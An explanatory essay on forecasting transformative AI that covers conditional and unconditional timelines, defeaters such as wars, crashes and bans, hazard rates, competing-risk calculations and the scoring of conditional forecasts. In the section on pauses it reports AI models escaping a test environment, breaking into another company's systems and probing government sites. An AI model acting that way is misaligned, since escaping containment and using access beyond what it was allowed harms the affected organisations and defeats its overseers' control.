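# Wars, pandemics, crashes, halts and human survival in forecasts of transformative AI

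## What a timeline forecast says, and what could stop AI progress

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone. Most people see only part of one, such as "a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030". Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has used the term in roughly this sense since 2016, and reports that most newcomers misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar. Other forecasters choose other milestones, such as AI that can replace a company's software engineers. Inferring the date of one milestone from the date of another requires an estimate of the time between them.

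Even with the milestone fixed, the 50% can mean three different things. In an as-fast-as-feasible forecast, the forecaster assumes that development goes as fast as technology allows and that nobody slows it on purpose. Alternatively, the forecaster may assume that no major disruption (a large war, pandemic, economic collapse or government ban) comes first, but still allow for ordinary friction, such as a company spending three extra months on testing. In an unconditional forecast, the 50% applies to the actual world, with every possible disruption counted at its own probability.

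Forecasters who agree on every fact can still give different probabilities if their forecasts assume different conditions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Imagine 100 equally likely ways events could unfold by the end of 2030. In 80 of them, no major disruption happens, and transformative AI arrives in 40 of those 80. In the other 20, a war, crash or ban intervenes, and it arrives in only 4. A forecaster who sets disruption aside says 50%, and one who counts all 100 futures says 44%. If the 80 undisturbed futures also lost their ordinary friction, perhaps 48 of them would reach transformative AI in time, so a forecaster who assumes top speed says 60%.

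### Median, mode and hazard rate

The median of a timeline forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the year in which it is most likely to arrive. The two can differ, just as the most common time for a bus ride may be 25 minutes even though half of all rides take more than 30. This happens because an accident can add an hour to the ride, but nothing can shorten it by that much.

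Forecasts of AI are skewed the same way. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose forecasters included Kokotajlo, put the chance of that milestone before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

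Readers easily confuse a forecast's modal year with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives rapidly. Seven months later, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Forethought remarks that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

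Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. It equals the probability that both things happen divided by the probability of the condition. A traveller might have a 90% chance of catching a flight if the trains run, but only a 75% chance after allowing for a possible rail strike. Kokotajlo's older forecast, for example, implied a 28% chance that the milestone would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. If the current term ends without the milestone arriving, the remaining probability is 72%, and the chance for the next term rises from 35% to 35 divided by 72, or about 49%, even if Kokotajlo has not changed his mind about anything.

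That 49% is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The unit here is a presidential term, though forecasters more often use a year. An old boiler with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 41% chance of failing within five years. The total is less than 50% because each year's 10% applies only if the boiler has not already failed.

Hazard rates can describe wars and market crashes as well as the arrival of AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model that treats each year as one trial at building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board), with a constant chance of success. Nobody knows that chance, so the modeller estimates it from past failures using a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession. The simplest version of the rule gives a chance of 1/(n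 + 2) after n failures and no successes. The estimate therefore falls a little with each year without AGI, even though the model assumes the true chance is constant.

### What counts as a defeater

Things that could interrupt AI progress are usually called "defeaters", a term from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that AI far beyond human intelligence will come "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they already have to create further intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He divided defeaters into situational ones, where circumstances are unfavourable, and motivational ones, where people lack the will or actively oppose the work. He thought motivational defeaters were more likely.

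A defeater is easier to date if it is defined more narrowly, as an event, other than a technical obstacle, that stops AI progress or delays it by years. A forecaster can give a hazard rate to a legal ban but not to a general loss of enthusiasm spread over decades, because only the ban happens on a particular date.

The definition of "defeater" excludes technical obstacles because they would hold AI back even in a peaceful world with unlimited money. One such obstacle that Chalmers discusses is diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain at the next step and 2.5% at the one after. He excluded such obstacles because, if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the claim that superintelligence will come absent defeaters would be close to trivial. Forecasters who assume AI development runs at full speed still account for technical obstacles.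 In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Eli Lifland moved his dates later partly because training data may prove a tighter bottleneck than the group's model assumes.

A slower trend also belongs in the forecaster's estimate of speed and is not a defeater, because the slowdown can't be traced to a particular day. For example, Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

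Harm caused by AI can be a defeater only if it happens before transformative AI arrives. A takeover by transformative AI doesn't qualify, because it would come too late to postpone that arrival. But if a weaker system helps someone make a pathogen in 2027, and the resulting pandemic closes laboratories for three years, that pandemic is a defeater like any other. Chalmers allowed for this possibility when he wrote that he could not exclude artificial systems bringing about such disasters.

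### Four hard cases

A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country delays that country's developers. But it may not change when transformative AI first appears anywhere, if the leading companies are in the country imposing the ban and keep their supply. The ban can therefore be a defeater for a forecast about China without affecting a forecast about the world. Its effect can also reverse with time. Forethought suggests that US export controls may well have backfired by 2035, after 13 years in which China had a reason to build its own chip industry.

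A fall in AI investment is harder to classify because its cause matters as much as its size. If a banking panic halts the construction of data centres for three years, the panic is a defeater. If investors leave because new models have stopped improving, the technical obstacle came first, and a forecaster who has already allowed for it should not lower the forecast again for the crash. Chalmers admitted that the line is blurry, since limited resources can count either as bad circumstances or as a sign that the capacity was never there. A gradual decline in spending counts only as a slower trend. A burst bubble can ruin companies without setting the field back by years if others take over their staff and equipment.

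War could slow AI progress or speed it up. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and predicts that the United States would lose access to Taiwanese production at least while the fighting lasted. It would still have the Arizona factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and whatever Intel could produce. It would also almost certainly stop selling chips to China, so the American lead in computing power might survive even as the world's total supply shrank. Meanwhile, both governments might pour money into military AI. That money would buy little at first if chips were scarce, but over several years it could pay for new factories. A war is a defeater only if its net effect is a delay of years, so the chance of a defeater is not the same as the chance of a war.

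A two-week pause at one company falls well short of stopping AI progress. Models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some aspects of training in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping, and that the companies preferred the word "pacing".

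OpenAI halted training again in September, and Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again. It resumed training on October 1, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Two readings of "50% by 2030" treat interruptions like these differently. Because they are deliberate slowdowns, a forecast of the fastest feasible course leaves them out, while one that excludes only major disruptions includes them. Every leading developer would have to observe 26 separate two-week pauses to delay the field by even one year.

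### Stop and delay, extinction and survival

A stop ends AI progress for good within the period forecast, while a delay postpones it by a finite time. How much the difference matters depends on the deadline. Suppose transformative AI would have arrived in 2029, but a war delays it by eight years, to 2037. The war has the same effect as a stop on whether it arrives by 2030, but no effect on whether it arrives by 2040. A five-year delay starting today would shift the whole distribution five years later, so the chance of arrival by 2040 would equal what the chance by 2035 would have been without the delay. A possible stop lowers the probability of arrival by every later date, so a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a stop before the milestone can assign at most 90% in total to all the dates in the forecast.

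Chalmers wrote that a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, and that global warfare or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology might end technological progress entirely before human-level AI is developed. He doubted that legal, financial or military measures could prevent its development indefinitely. On that view, a ban would normally only delay it.

Extinction would stop AI progress permanently, because nobody would remain to resume the work. A catastrophe that leaves survivors is usually a delay, but if rebuilding took two centuries, a forecast that ends in 2100 would have to record it as a stop. A probability conditional on human survival excludes only extinction, so it must still account for a nuclear war that leaves three billion survivors and sets research back thirty years. The difference also affects what people can learn from history, because the historical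 record can only include catastrophes that humanity survived.

### Who needs which forecast

A legislator weighing a halt needs to know what happens without one. An unconditional forecast can't show her this, because it already includes the chance that she and her colleagues vote for the halt. If a halt looks likely, the expected date of transformative AI moves later, which makes the danger look remote and the case for halting seem weaker than it is. She should ask for one forecast that assumes a halt and one that assumes none, with both including the chance of wars and crashes that she does not control. An as-fast-as-feasible forecast is useful to her mainly for showing how little time there may be. Kokotajlo, who makes such forecasts, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management on September 30, 2026, according to the blog of his group, the AI Futures Project. Six weeks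 earlier, he and his co-authors had announced in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would from then on assume the fastest technically feasible course.

Someone choosing a career needs the unconditional forecast, which allows for wars and bans, because they will live through whatever happens. The whole distribution is more useful than its median. A Forethought essay gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have a real effect. The essay puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, which leaves a 4 in 5 chance that the book comes out in time. The same calculation applies to a doctorate or a new research field. People who based it on a forecast that assumes AI advances as fast as feasible would give up on slow projects too readily.

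An investor also needs the unconditional forecast, but broken down by cause, because different reasons for transformative AI not arriving by 2030 can have opposite effects on a portfolio. A ban on training larger models might leave chip factories busy with existing products, while a war over Taiwan could close them. Forethought also raises the possibility that a bubble bursts before 2035 and ruins the overextended companies that moved first. Their shareholders could then lose their money even if they had predicted the date of transformative AI correctly.

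## What existing forecasts assume about disruption

Few forecasters state plainly whether their dates allow for wars, crashes and bans. Some put a condition in the question, and others add one in a later clarification. Many leave the reader to infer it from the definition of the milestone.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys contain the most explicit conditions. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a conference when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The 35 who replied gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a broader condition in their survey of 2012 and 2013, telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They asked when a machine would be able to do most human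 professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 answered, and the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 of the 170 did so for the 90% date, even though the condition had already removed extinction and war as reasons. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Counting each "never" as later than any year moves the median for 90% from the middle of the 142 people who named a year to about the 60th percentile of that group, which is probably some time after 2075.

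The same condition appears in the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), directly above the question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. The respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would reach this milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. Those figures are now mainly a record of what researchers thought less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

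Neither team told respondents how severe a disruption must be to count. A law against the largest training runs would stop much AI research but not affect chemistry or medicine, so respondents might disagree about whether the condition excluded it. The 2020 pandemic closed laboratories in many countries two years before the first of Müller and Bostrom's median dates, and their wording doesn't make clear whether it violated the condition.

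AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a law that only kept machines out of hospitals should not have changed their answers. A narrower task, such as folding laundry, counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to". This condition rules out most of what Chalmers called motivational defeaters, because a laboratory's unwillingness no longer matters. It doesn't rule out a war that destroys the laboratory, and the task questions did not mention disruption.

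The 2023 survey also asked a similar question about when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Only the question about tasks included the no-disruption condition. Grace and colleagues list this difference as one possible reason for the gap of almost 70 years between the two 50% dates. Another is that the question about all occupations came just after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

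The missing condition is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A straight line between the two dates for tasks gives a probability of about 30% by 2037, against 10% for occupations. If both questions describe the same event, the condition could explain this difference only if respondents believed that disruption would prevent the event in two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise happen within 14 years. A change of question format unrelated to disruption doubled the waiting time. Respondents who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

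### How the AI Futures Project changed its condition

The AI Futures Project published forecast dates for more than a year before settling the assumptions behind them. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Lifland's settings, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave a median of late 2030 for this milestone. He then moved the median to mid-2032, and the date by which he thought the milestone 90% likely from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might be wrong and training data might run short. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI still would not exist in 2050.

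Adjustments like Lifland's are easy to misread. The limitations he described were technical, but he called part of his adjustment an allowance for "unknown unknowns", which a reader might take to include a war over Taiwan. A reader who assumes that the extra 18 months already cover war will leave war out of the forecast. Adding a delay for war to a forecast that already includes it would count it twice.

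In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates were for the actual world or for one in which, for example, no government steps in to slow AI. Its supplementary materials had implied that the authors were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and they edited the supplementary materials to match.

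The group's stated reason for the choice was that such a forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. The choice is reasonable, since the group's models use data on coding speed, computing power and revenue, which are little help in predicting what a legislature will do. But readers who want a date for the actual world have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves, and most of them know less about AI policy than the group does.

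The admission also makes the group's older forecasts harder to use. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. If an author had been allowing for slowdowns, part of the change in their forecast between April and August would come from the new condition rather than new evidence. The group did not identify who had assumed what.

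The August forecasts all assume that nobody slows AI down, so their differences are real disagreements. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Lifland therefore left a 10% chance that the milestone would take more than 44 years. That long tail reflects doubt about the technology rather than an allowance for war or regulation. The group called these forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning only that each forecaster had adjusted the model's output by judgement. Halstead, for instance, lowered the model's 70% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 to 60% because it felt too confident.

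The group's November 2026 forecast concerned a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. An AI company would rather rely on this system alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Before that forecast, even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

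The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. They then extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most gave dates in 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. None of these calculations includes a war or a ban.

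Read literally, "no substantial deliberate slowdown" is a weaker condition than "as fast as technically feasible". It allows a small pause at one company, which isn't substantial, and a pandemic or an earthquake in Taiwan, which isn't deliberate. The trends behind the forecast include neither a pandemic nor such an earthquake. In the same post, the authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would violate the forecast's condition.

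A forecast can also omit disruption because of how it is written. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland discussed what happens when people write a scenario by choosing the most likely event at each step. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very disruptive, the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing of the kind happens, so the finished scenario contains no such event, even though the chance of at least one over three years is 67%. Lifland thought he and his co-authors should probably have put more such events into *AI 2027*.

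### Models based on computing power

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and estimated when that much would become affordable. According to Epoch AI, the framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck and uses it as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. A training run could become affordable before anyone carries it out, for example if chips were cheap but a ban forbade their use.

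Cotra knew that the date when developers could afford the computing for transformative AI could differ from the date when it arrived. Hadshar, who wrote about AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes her warning that the model probably overstates the chance for the first few years, because datasets, testing or "regulatory compliance" might hold developers back even after they could afford the computing. She expected the model to understate the chance several decades out, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then. For 10 to 50 years ahead, she did not know which error would be larger and used the output as a rough estimate. Her warning covers ordinary obstacles but not war or economic collapse.

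Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE start from the same kind of estimate and add the effect of AI on AI research. As the AI Futures Project describes them, they divide research into many tasks, assume that AI does a growing share of them, and model how labour and computing power produce better software. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, while newer data on computing and algorithms bring the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Neither description includes a chance of war or a ban. A user could simulate a war by temporarily cutting the growth of computing power, but would have to choose the size and length of the cut.

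The model that treats each year as one trial at building AGI also doesn't address disruption directly. But its evidence is the real history of AI research, including years when funding dried up, so it already reflects setbacks like those. It doesn't reflect a nuclear war, because none has happened during that history. It gives much lower probabilities of AGI than the other models, at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These are low mainly because of decades of failure to build AGI, so they provide little information about the risk of war.

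### Tournaments and forecasting sites

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts debated long-range questions. They stopped updating their answers a month before ChatGPT came out. One question asked when it would first be publicly known that developers had trained and tested a single system that met four criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner and learning a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The question set no conditions, such as the absence of war, so a forecaster who expected a war to delay such a system should have given a later date.

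The teams' written explanations, which Hadshar collects, show that some forecasters allowed for disruption. One team noted that wars might halt progress but might also speed it up through an arms race. Others mentioned legislation, deliberate slowing and attacks on AI systems by hostile states or criminals. In one team, the latest forecast for the four-part system was "never", because the estimated chance of human extinction over the long term was above 5%, leaving no year by which the system was 95% likely to have arrived.

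Other forecasters mentioned disruption without including it in their numbers. On a separate question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, one team's argument for a 100% chance by 2050 included the concession that a catastrophe unrelated to AI could set humanity back by years or decades, which is inconsistent with a 100% chance. The tournament's medians therefore combine forecasts from people who accounted for disruption carefully, people who only mentioned it and people who may never have considered it. The same forecasters also estimated the chances of several catastrophes, but the tournament didn't require them to make those estimates consistent with their dates for AI.

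Expected disruption can also affect a forecast through the model's inputs. Hadshar and the institute fed some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, which then gave about a 20% chance that the computing needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050, compared with about 46% using Cotra's own inputs. One team had considered possible legislation or public resistance in its reasoning about the largest training runs. Some of the difference may therefore come from expected disruption, although Cotra's model does not include it.

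In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. It defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date in October 2022 was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. By December 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and the betting site Manifold put the median date at 2030. The milestone definitions make no exception for war or regulation, so the forecasts are unconditional in form, but they don't show how much each forecaster allowed for disruption. Samotsvety's 19% chance of no AGI by 2100 could reflect technical failure, bans, extinction or any mixture of them. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published one of the few estimates that give disruptions their own probabilities.

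### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | No global catastrophe halts progress | 50% by 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Science continues without major negative disruption | 50% by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | Science continues without major negative disruption | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
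| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans | None stated | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Silent on disasters; notes regulatory friction | 50% by 2050 |
| GATE, median settings | AGI | None in the model's description | 2034 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | System that meets four criteria | None; some forecasters counted defeaters | 50% by 2060 |
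| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Turing test against a top-5% human | None stated | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | AGI | None stated | 50% by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Unclear until August 2026 | 50% by mid-2028 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | Automated Coder | As fast as technically feasible | 50% by November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030, depending on the author |
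| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

The survey's 2047 and the superforecasters' 2060 come from different people, asked a year apart about different milestones, so the 13-year gap between them doesn't measure the delay from disruption. The milestone alone can change an answer a lot. The superforecasters gave about a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100. In a follow-up survey, they gave only 13% to AGI by 2070 when the definition required AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or an equally profound transformation. When transformative AI meant that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a year, they gave 3.8%.

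Forecasts are safer to compare when they share the same milestone and condition. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording, so the move from 2060 to 2047 for machines that can do every task shows that researchers' expectations changed. The second survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the added venues held similar opinions. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians are also comparable and differ by 26 months.

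Forecasts that assume different conditions can appear to disagree about technology. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with the AI Futures Project's November forecast and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He attached no condition to that figure, but in the next sentence he wrote that it would surprise him to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". If his 2027 figure allows for the chance of a slowdown, it may be lower than the group's for that reason alone. He may well disagree about the technology too, but we cannot tell from the figure.

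### Scoring a forecast when its condition fails

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If there is no such slowdown and the milestone arrives in time, the forecaster scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If it doesn't arrive, the score is 0.6², or 0.36. If governments halt training in June 2027, the usual rule is to cancel the forecast and leave it unscored, as a bookmaker refunds bets on a cancelled match.

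That rule is open to dispute when the condition is vague. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and people could argue about whether a longer pause of the same kind would be "substantial". A forecaster whose date had passed without the milestone would have a reason to say yes. To prevent such disputes, the forecaster can define the condition beforehand, for example as any law or agreement that stops at least two of the three leading developers from training larger models for six months, and name someone else to judge whether it has been met. The definition should also cover a milestone that arrives despite a slowdown. Strictly, the forecast is void in that case too, even though the outcome supports the people who expected the milestone early.

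Cancelling the whole forecast also discards evidence from before the halt. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by November 2027. If a halt began that month and no such system existed, his forecast for 2028 would be void, but the system would already have failed to arrive in the period to which he gave half his probability. Lifland, who put most of his probability later, would have done better. Scoring the two men on the period before the halt is fair only if the halt was unrelated to the pace of AI progress, which is doubtful because rapid progress is a reason to halt.

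Forecasters can also make predictions that come due while the condition still holds. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. When Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-times speedup from METR's report, they treated it as evidence against their model and began looking for the error. They could do this without waiting for the milestone or finding out whether anyone would slow AI down first.

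An unconditional forecast can always be scored as long as someone survives to score it, but a forecaster can score well despite bad reasoning. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance because he thinks AI has reached its technical limits, and another gives it 10% because she expects a war. If a war then prevents transformative AI, both get the same excellent score.

A forecaster can avoid both problems by also publishing the chance of the condition. Suppose she gives a 75% chance that no substantial slowdown happens by the deadline and a 60% chance of the milestone if none does. Together these imply a 45% chance of the milestone without a slowdown, a 30% chance of neither and a 25% chance of a slowdown, which cover every possible outcome. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so she scores ln 0.45 if the milestone arrives without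 a slowdown. This equals ln 0.75 + ln 0.60, so her judgements of politics and technology are scored separately. If a slowdown does come, she scores ln 0.25 for the politics, and her judgement of technology is not scored.

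## How to calculate the effect of events that may come first

A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of prostate cancer, so anyone predicting deaths from prostate cancer has to allow for heart attacks. Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. AI forecasters can use the statisticians' methods to turn a forecast that assumes no war or ban into one that accounts for the chance of either.

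*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as any event that makes it impossible for the event of interest to occur. In a forecast of transformative AI, extinction and any other permanent stop to AI development are competing events, while delays need a slightly different calculation.

### Net and crude probability

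The cause-specific hazard is the hazard rate of one event, given that neither it nor any competing event has happened yet. For prostate cancer, it is the death rate from that cancer among men who are still alive. The cumulative incidence is the probability that the event happens by a certain date, allowing for competing events that may happen first. A man who dies of a heart attack never counts toward the cumulative incidence of death from prostate cancer.

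The net probability of dying of cancer by a certain date is what the probability would be if nothing else could kill the patient. The crude probability, which is the same as the cumulative incidence, takes into account that the patient may die of something else first. According to SEER's *Determining the Appropriate Cancer Survival Measure for a Specific Analysis*, a guide from the US government's cancer statistics programme, net measures are useful for tracking cancer control over time because changes in deaths from other causes don't affect them. Crude measures describe the mortality patients actually experience.

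An unconditional forecast of transformative AI gives a crude probability, while a forecast that assumes no defeater can occur gives a net probability. Many published forecasts mix the two, such as those that exclude only deliberate slowdowns. Assuming that a defeater cannot occur also differs from selecting the futures in which it happens not to occur, and this difference matters most for government halts.

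Confusing the two kinds of probability can produce impossible totals. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) gives the example of 81 cancer patients who received transplants of donor cells. The analysis counted whichever came first within three years, relapse or death from the treatment. A method that ignores the competition between these events gave a 58% chance of death from treatment and a 50% chance of relapse. These add up to 108%, even though some patients were alive and free of disease. The correct figures were 50% for death from treatment and 30% for relapse. The first two figures total more than 100% because each describes a hypothetical world in which the other event never happens.

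### Two constant hazards

The simplest case has two constant hazards. Suppose transformative AI has a hazard of 0.10 a year and a permanent stop has a hazard of 0.02 a year, both invented numbers. A hazard of 0.10 means that if AI has not already arrived, the chance that it arrives on any given day is 0.10 divided by 365. Over a year, these daily chances combine to 9.5%.

If nothing could stop progress, the chance that transformative AI had not arrived after t years would be e^(−0.10t), where e is about 2.718. After ten years, that chance would be e^(−1), or 36.8%, so the probability of arrival would be 63.2%.

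If a stop is possible, the hazards add up to 0.12, and the chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−0.12t). AI can arrive on a given day only if neither event happened earlier. Its chance of arriving that day is therefore the daily chance from its own hazard multiplied by e^(−0.12t). Adding up all the days until year t gives the cumulative incidence of AI:

(0.10 / 0.12) × (1 − e^(−0.12t))

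The first part of the formula is the share of cases in which AI comes first, and the second part is the chance that either event has happened by year t. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* applies the same formula to COVID-19 patients, who either die in hospital or leave it alive.

After ten years, the formula gives a 58.2% chance that AI has arrived, an 11.6% chance that a stop came first, and a 30.1% chance that neither has happened. As the years pass, the second part of the formula approaches 1, so the eventual probability of AI is 0.10 divided by 0.12, or 83.3%. With no possibility of a stop, it would be 100%.

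A stop can prevent AI from arriving only if it comes first. Multiplying the net probability of 63.2% by the 81.9% chance of no stop in ten years therefore gives a result that is too low, 51.8%. It leaves out futures in which AI arrives before a stop would have occurred, for example with AI in year 2 and a stop in year 9.

A constant hazard suits some defeaters better than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate while the world remains vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a single event. Nuclear war is a state risk, so a constant hazard is a reasonable first approximation. A scheduled vote on a ban is more like a step risk, so a forecaster should put its probability on the date of the vote instead of spreading it over a decade.

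The hazard of AI also varies over time in most forecasts. For a forecast of any shape, the forecaster can take the probability that AI would arrive in each period if nothing stopped it, multiply it by the chance that no stop happens before then, and add up the results. Suppose she gives AI a 40% chance of arriving in the first five years, 25% in the next five and 25% in the twenty after that, if nothing stops it. With a stop hazard of 0.02 per year, the chance of reaching the middle of each period without a stop is 95%, 86% and 67%. The three probabilities fall to 38%, 21.5% and 16.8%, so the chance of AI within 30 years falls from 90% to about 76%. About 60% of the loss comes from the last period.

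### A pause instead of a stop

Suppose a single shock, such as a war, has a 20% chance of striking at year 3, and nothing else threatens progress. AI again has a hazard of 0.10 a year. If the shock doesn't strike, the chance of AI by year 10 is 63.2%. If it strikes and pauses progress for five years, only five of the ten years count, three before the pause and two after it, so the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 63.2% + 0.2 × 39.3%, or 58.4%.

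If the shock stops progress for good, only the first three years count, and the chance of AI in that case is 25.9%. The weighted figure is then 55.8%. At year 10, a permanent stop is therefore only 2.6 percentage points worse than a five-year pause, but the gap grows with the deadline:

| Deadline | No shock possible | 20% chance of a five-year pause | 20% chance of a permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
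| Year 5 | 39.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Year 10 | 63.2% | 58.4% | 55.8% |
| Year 20 | 86.5% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Year 40 | 98.2% | 97.9% | 83.7% |

The possible pause and the possible stop lower the probability of transformative AI by the same amount for every deadline up to year 8, when the pause would end. For a deadline of year 40, the possible pause lowers it by less than half a percentage point, while the possible stop lowers it by more than 14. A forecaster with a distant deadline should therefore spend more effort on whether a war could end AI research for good than on whether it would close laboratories for three years or six.

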